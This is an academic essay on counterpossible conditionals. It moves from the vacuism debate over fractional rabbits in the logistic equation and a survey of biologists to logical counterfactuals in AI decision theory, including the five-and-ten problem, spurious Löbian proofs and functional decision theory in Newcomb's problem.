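Mathematicians sometimes have to break the rule. Williamson's version of the classic proof that there is no largest prime uses two counterfactuals whose consequents contradict each other. If p were the largest prime, then p! + 1, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p, would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite, because it is larger than p.

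Non-vacuists accept exceptions too. Dohrn credits Berto and colleagues with this example: if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining, and also it would not be raining. In both examples, however, contradictory conclusions follow from the antecedent itself. This doesn't happen with the logistic equation, so a non-vacuist can allow these exceptions and still trust the rule about rabbits.

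McLoone, Grützner and Stuart accept that biologists may use Williamson's rule, but deny that a judgment resting on correct mathematical inference can be a misfire. They note that Williamson exempts counterfactual judgments based on mathematical reasoning from doubt. A vacuist can answer that the mathematics shows only that the rabbits would *not* die out, which both sides accept. Concluding that "they would die out" is false requires a further principle about conditionals, which calculus does not supply. Williamson also says that the problem with counterpossibles lies in rejecting conditionals, not in accepting them.

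McLoone, Grützner and Stuart also try to turn Williamson's 2017 essay against vacuism. After calling such population models impossible, Williamson adds that we can still distinguish what follows from the equations, what is inconsistent with them and what is neither. They take this as an admission that people reason non-vacuously about impossible scenarios. But a vacuist can accept Williamson's remark, because it concerns only what the equations entail. Leveling off follows from the logistic equation, extinction is inconsistent with it, and having long ears is neither. These distinctions may be all that an ecologist needs from the model. The vacuist must still say that an ecologist who calls the extinction conditional false is mistaken, even though the ecologist is right about the model, because the conditional is vacuously true.

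Williamson also suggests that people avoid impossible suppositions by imagining something possible instead. For the conditional about Hobbes secretly squaring the circle, they might imagine Hobbes secretly proving an important theorem. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart reply that this cannot work for the rabbits, because their survival in the model depends on the impossible assumption. Their survival does depend on the population being continuous, but one could imagine a continuous population of something other than rabbits, as Godfrey-Smith's wording allows.

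### A survey of biologists

McLoone, Grützner and Stuart also asked biologists about the two rabbit conditionals, to find out whether scientists agree with philosophers about them. They recruited a convenience sample by sending a link to biologists at universities in North America and Europe and by posting on social media. The final sample had 86 people, half of whom had a PhD in biology. Only six named ecology as the field they knew best.

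All participants got the questions in the same order. They first read that the logistic equation assumes fractional rabbits. They then learned the difference between natural and metaphysical impossibility, and said which applied to fractional rabbits. After that, they saw a graph of the population leveling off at the carrying capacity and judged the two conditionals.

| Conditional | True | False | "I don't know" |
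|---|---|---|---|
| The population would eventually equal the carrying capacity | 51 | 25 | none reported |
| The population would eventually go extinct | 14 | 54 | 16 |

The paper reports that 54 of 68 people, or 79%, called the extinction conditional false and that nobody answered "I don't know". But elsewhere it mentions 84 answers, 16 of them "I don't know". Counting these lowers the share to 64%, still a clear majority. Those who explained why they called the conditional false generally appealed to the mathematics. Nobody who called either conditional true gave the impossibility of the antecedent as the reason.

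The faulty wording of the first conditional probably reduced support for it. People with PhDs were more likely than others to call it false (18 of 38 did), and the authors suggest that they may have been "overthinking". Some people objected that N never quite reaches K. Their answers support the authors' main claim, since they rejected a counterpossible because of what the mathematics implies.

Of the 69 participants who classified fractional rabbits, only 29 called them metaphysically impossible, and 35 called them metaphysically possible. For those 35, both conditionals were ordinary counterfactuals rather than counterpossibles. This is awkward for anyone who wants philosophers to defer to scientists, although biologists have no special authority on metaphysical possibility.

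The authors found no significant association between these classifications and answers about extinction (p = .33), and concluded that the two groups judged the conditional alike. The sample is too small to show that. If 80% of people like the 35 would call the conditional false, but only 60% of people like the 29 would, a standard test on groups of this size would miss the difference more than half the time.

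Contrary to Iranzo-Ribera, the survey only partly answers Dohrn's complaint that philosophers invented the evidence. It shows that many biologists share McLoone's verdicts when given the conditionals and a graph. Dohrn wanted examples of scientists relying on such conditionals in their own arguments, and the survey was not a search for them. Its results also cannot settle whether McLoone or Williamson is right, because Williamson's rule predicts the same majority answers. One participant even seems to have followed the rule, reasoning that the population would end up near K, which is not zero, and so would not go extinct.

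## Logical counterfactuals in decision theory

Ecologists may be able to do without counterpossibles, as Dohrn argues, but some theories of rational choice seem to require them. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options, usually by considering what would happen if it took each one. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program. It has only one output in a given situation, and someone who knew its source code could in principle prove what that output is. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if such a program gave an output that it provably does not give.

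Soares and Fallenstein (2015) came to logical counterfactuals in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* while trying to define a good decision, so that designers of AI systems would have a standard for judging practical methods. They wanted a procedure that takes a description of a world and an agent in it, and identifies the agent's best action. When the agent is a deterministic part of that world, the procedure has to describe what would happen if the agent did something that it doesn't do.

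Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty by comparison with a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures on the screen. An agent that is part of its own world has no such function, because its choice is one of the facts about that world.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the standard example, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Let A be the output of the agent's program and U the payoff. A second program describes the world and pays whatever the agent takes:

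- If A = 10, then U = 10.
- If A = 5, then U = 5.

The agent should obviously take the 10. But suppose its program outputs 5. Then "A = 10" is false as a matter of mathematics, like a wrong answer to a sum, and vacuism makes both of these conditionals true:

- If the agent's program output 10, the agent would get 10.
- If the agent's program output 10, the agent would get 0.

To rank the options, the agent needs one payoff for each. Under vacuism, conditionals about the option that the agent doesn't take are true whatever payoff they assign to it, so these conditionals can't show that taking the 5 was a mistake.

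Conditional probabilities fail in a similar way. The probability of getting 10 given that the agent takes the 10 is the probability of both divided by the probability of taking the 10. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, this ratio is 0/0.

### How a search for proofs can settle on 5

An agent could instead rely on what it can prove about its options. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that works like this:

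1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

The "if" here is the simple one of elementary logic. If the search is long enough, the program always takes the 5, even though it does so only when it can prove that the 5 pays more.

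The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which any proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof with x greater than y, and the agent outputs 5.
2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. "A = 10" is false, so the second half of P is also true, because in elementary logic a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
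4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and more thinking won't lead the agent to reject it. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5.

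The agent could instead search for proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first comparison it proves. In the simple version of the problem, it takes the 10, because a very short proof shows that each bill pays its face value. But if we replace the payoff program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyze, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

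A design that Soares and Fallenstein describe does better. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and chooses the first option that provably yields the payoff under consideration. In the five-and-ten problem it starts with a payoff of 10. A proof that taking the 5 yields 10 would make the agent take the 5 and get only 5, so the proof would have a false conclusion. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists. There is an easy proof that taking the 10 yields 10, so the agent takes the 10. (This is an idealization, since no real computer can always find out whether a proof exists.)

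However, this method can give wrong answers about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so one can prove that if it output "Medium", it would get 3. The method may therefore name Medium as the program's best option. So a proof search can lead an agent to the right action without giving the right answers about what would have happened otherwise.

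### Do the rabbits help?

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* is the closest philosophical treatment of these conditionals. It cites neither McLoone nor Jenny, so the comparison with the rabbits has to start from the examples themselves.

In the rabbit example, what can be proved from the antecedent is a good guide to what would happen, because the assumptions of the logistic equation are mathematically consistent. McLoone could therefore rely on mathematics to support one rabbit conditional and exclude the other. The antecedent that the agent takes the 10 contradicts a theorem, so in classical logic it implies every payoff, and mathematics supports both of the agent's conditionals.

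The impossible-worlds semantics of McLoone, Grützner and Stuart doesn't help either, since they restrict it to antecedents that don't conflict with logic or mathematics. It is easy to see why. Mathematical truths hold at all of its worlds, so if the program provably outputs 5, it outputs 5 at every one. But for a conditional to be true, there must be a world where its antecedent and consequent are both true. (They state this condition with "if", but need "only if" as well to make the extinction conditional false.)

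So every conditional that begins "if the program output 10" is false, even "if the program output 10, it would output 10". Vacuism assigns every payoff to the option the agent doesn't take, and this semantics assigns that option no payoff, so the agent can't rank its options under either.

One could add worlds where mathematics fails. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) distinguishes worlds that obey classical logic from "anti-logical" worlds, which need not. The first group includes metaphysically impossible worlds, such as those where gold has atomic number 50, and would also include worlds where the size of a rabbit population varies continuously. If arithmetic counts as part of the logic, a world where the agent's program outputs 10 must be anti-logical.

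At anti-logical worlds, any combination of sentences can be true. The program might output 10 while the payoff is 10, 0, or both. A conditional is true if its consequent holds at all the worlds a selection function picks out for the antecedent. When the antecedent is logically impossible, the basic system requires only that it be true at those worlds. A stronger system also requires that there be at least one such world. The two conditionals about taking the 10 can now differ in truth value, which is what the agent needs, but the logic doesn't determine which of them is true.

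### Oracles and substitution

Jenny's conditionals about decidability are more like the agent's, because their antecedent also conflicts with provable mathematics. Computability theorists can still distinguish Jenny's two conditionals precisely by using an oracle, the imaginary source of answers in Rogers's definition of reducibility.

*Hypercomputation* (Sicard-Ramírez 2024) quotes a passage in which Martin Davis imagines that an extraterrestrial visitor might one day give us an oracle for a function that no algorithm computes. Davis thinks this will never happen, but the theory doesn't depend on it. A theorem about oracle programs describes what a program can compute *given* the answers to some problem. No contradiction arises, because the answers are an input.

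The same approach works for the five-and-ten problem. Replacing the agent's output in the payoff program with a variable x gives the function u(x) = x, with u(5) = 5 and u(10) = 10. These are facts of arithmetic whatever the agent does, and they show that 10 is the better choice. Dohrn recommends this kind of replacement, which swaps a counterpossible for an ordinary statement about a function.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes down such a function has already solved most of the problem by dividing the world into an agent and a space where the agent goes. We can do this from outside the problem, but an agent inside the world has to find out where to divide it.

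### A predictor with an equivalent program

The cut is hardest to make when something else computes the same thing as the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor works by running a program, Q, that is equivalent to the agent's program but written in a different programming language.

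| | Q outputs "one box" | Q outputs "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we substitute only for the agent's own output, we compare payoffs within a column, and taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. If we also substitute for Q's output, we compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, and taking one box is much better. Which comparison is right depends on whether Q's output would be different if the agent's were different. This is a logical counterfactual, so substitution has not removed the problem.

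Causal decision theory ranks options by their effects. It recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can't affect a prediction the predictor has already made. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) recommends taking one. It says an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best outcome, supposing that everything that depends on that output changes with it. The paper compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but they must agree if both work properly. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, this reasoning gives an expected $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

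Philosophers disagree about whether taking one box is rational, and Kocurek sides with causal decision theory. But functional decision theory has a further problem, because a mathematical function can't give a different output for the same input in any possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory therefore needs counterpossibles, and call the lack of a satisfactory account of them its main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They consider having the agent imagine that it used a different decision function, which is possible. But the predictor's forecast is about the agent's actual function. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent would also have to imagine that the predictor treats its actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which again requires a counterpossible.

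Perhaps we could extend substitution with a rule about which programs to include. Including only exact copies of the agent's code would leave out Q, but including every program that provably has the same output would include too much. For example, if the agent provably takes one box, the broader rule would include a program that always prints "one box", even though that program has nothing to do with the agent.

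Requiring the programs to agree in every situation would exclude a predictor that is right only 99% of the time. No general method exists, either, for determining whether two programs agree on every input. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept that a full statement of functional decision theory needs a theory of similarity between algorithms as well as one of logical counterfactuals.

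### Surgery on a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph to avoid evaluating the counterpossible directly. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. To work out the result of an action, Judea Pearl sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares add a variable for the output of the decision function, with arrows to both the agent's act and the prediction. Setting this variable to "one box" changes both. No contradiction appears, because the graph represents the output as a value that one can set and omits the code that determines it.

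The objection is that one must already know which counterfactuals are true to draw the graph. The arrow from the decision function to the prediction means that the prediction would be different if the function's output were different. Pearl explains how to discover causal arrows through observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a procedure for drawing the graph would recognize the agent's algorithm if it were written in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscure code.

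*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also leaves this question open. It drops game theory's usual assumption that other agents' policies stay fixed when one agent's policy changes, and explicitly represents the possible connections between policies. This can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting if the other's choice is fixed. But its definition of equilibrium assumes a commonly agreed method for evaluating counterfactuals.

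### Probabilities for unproved outputs

Someone can know a program's code without having worked out its output, just as mathematicians can reason about a conjecture they haven't proved. An agent could therefore give "my program outputs 10" a probability between 0 and 1, and calculate its expected payoff conditional on that statement without dividing by zero.

However, the condition may also be evidence of something strange. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to turn out badly because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

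The same can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent thinks that it would take the 10 only because of a fault, and that a faulty agent would lose the money nine times out of ten. Its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 5. The agent therefore takes the 5 and never finds out that a working agent could have taken the 10.

One remedy is to make the agent try each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience. But a random trial may not show what would happen if the agent took the option as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but nobody would hire the agent if it were programmed to steal.

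### Before the agent has chosen

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an agent normally doesn't know what it will choose while it is still deciding. So we might read "if I took the 10, I would get 10" as being about what is possible as far as the agent knows, similar to Dohrn's epistemic reading of counterfactuals about refuted theories. But not knowing the choice doesn't protect an agent from spurious proofs. The proof-searching program hasn't yet chosen when it proves that the 10 would pay nothing, and it chooses the 5 because of that proof.

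Another way Kocurek makes the antecedent possible is to read "my decision algorithm" as whichever algorithm the agent happens to use. The agent could have used a different one, so "if my decision algorithm recommended one box" is an ordinary counterfactual. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people, since they don't know what algorithm they follow, and is enough to give functional decision theory's verdict on Newcomb's problem.

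The reading works well if the predictor examined the agent, because if the agent had used a different algorithm, the predictor would have examined that algorithm and made a different prediction. It works less well for two agents on opposite sides of the universe whose programs are equivalent by coincidence, because if one had used a different program, the other would presumably still have used its actual one. Kocurek also accepts that an artificial agent with access to its source code might be certain which function it uses and that it would use that function whatever the output. Such an agent would again have to reason about a counterpossible.

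Kocurek suggests that these agents treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To suppose that the function outputs "one box", the agent considers an interpretation of the words involved that makes this true, and asks what else is true on that interpretation. This also answers Wolfgang Schwarz's worry that supposing a contradiction could give a sentence and its negation each a probability of 1, when their probabilities should add up to 1. The word "not" can have a new meaning in the agent's supposition, while the theorist who states the laws of probability uses it in the ordinary sense.

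But under many interpretations, the agent's function outputs "one box". Some of these also change the output of the predictor's program, and others don't. Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and admits that in a sense the problem remains. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would need to know which of these interpretations to use before it could tell whether to take one box or both.
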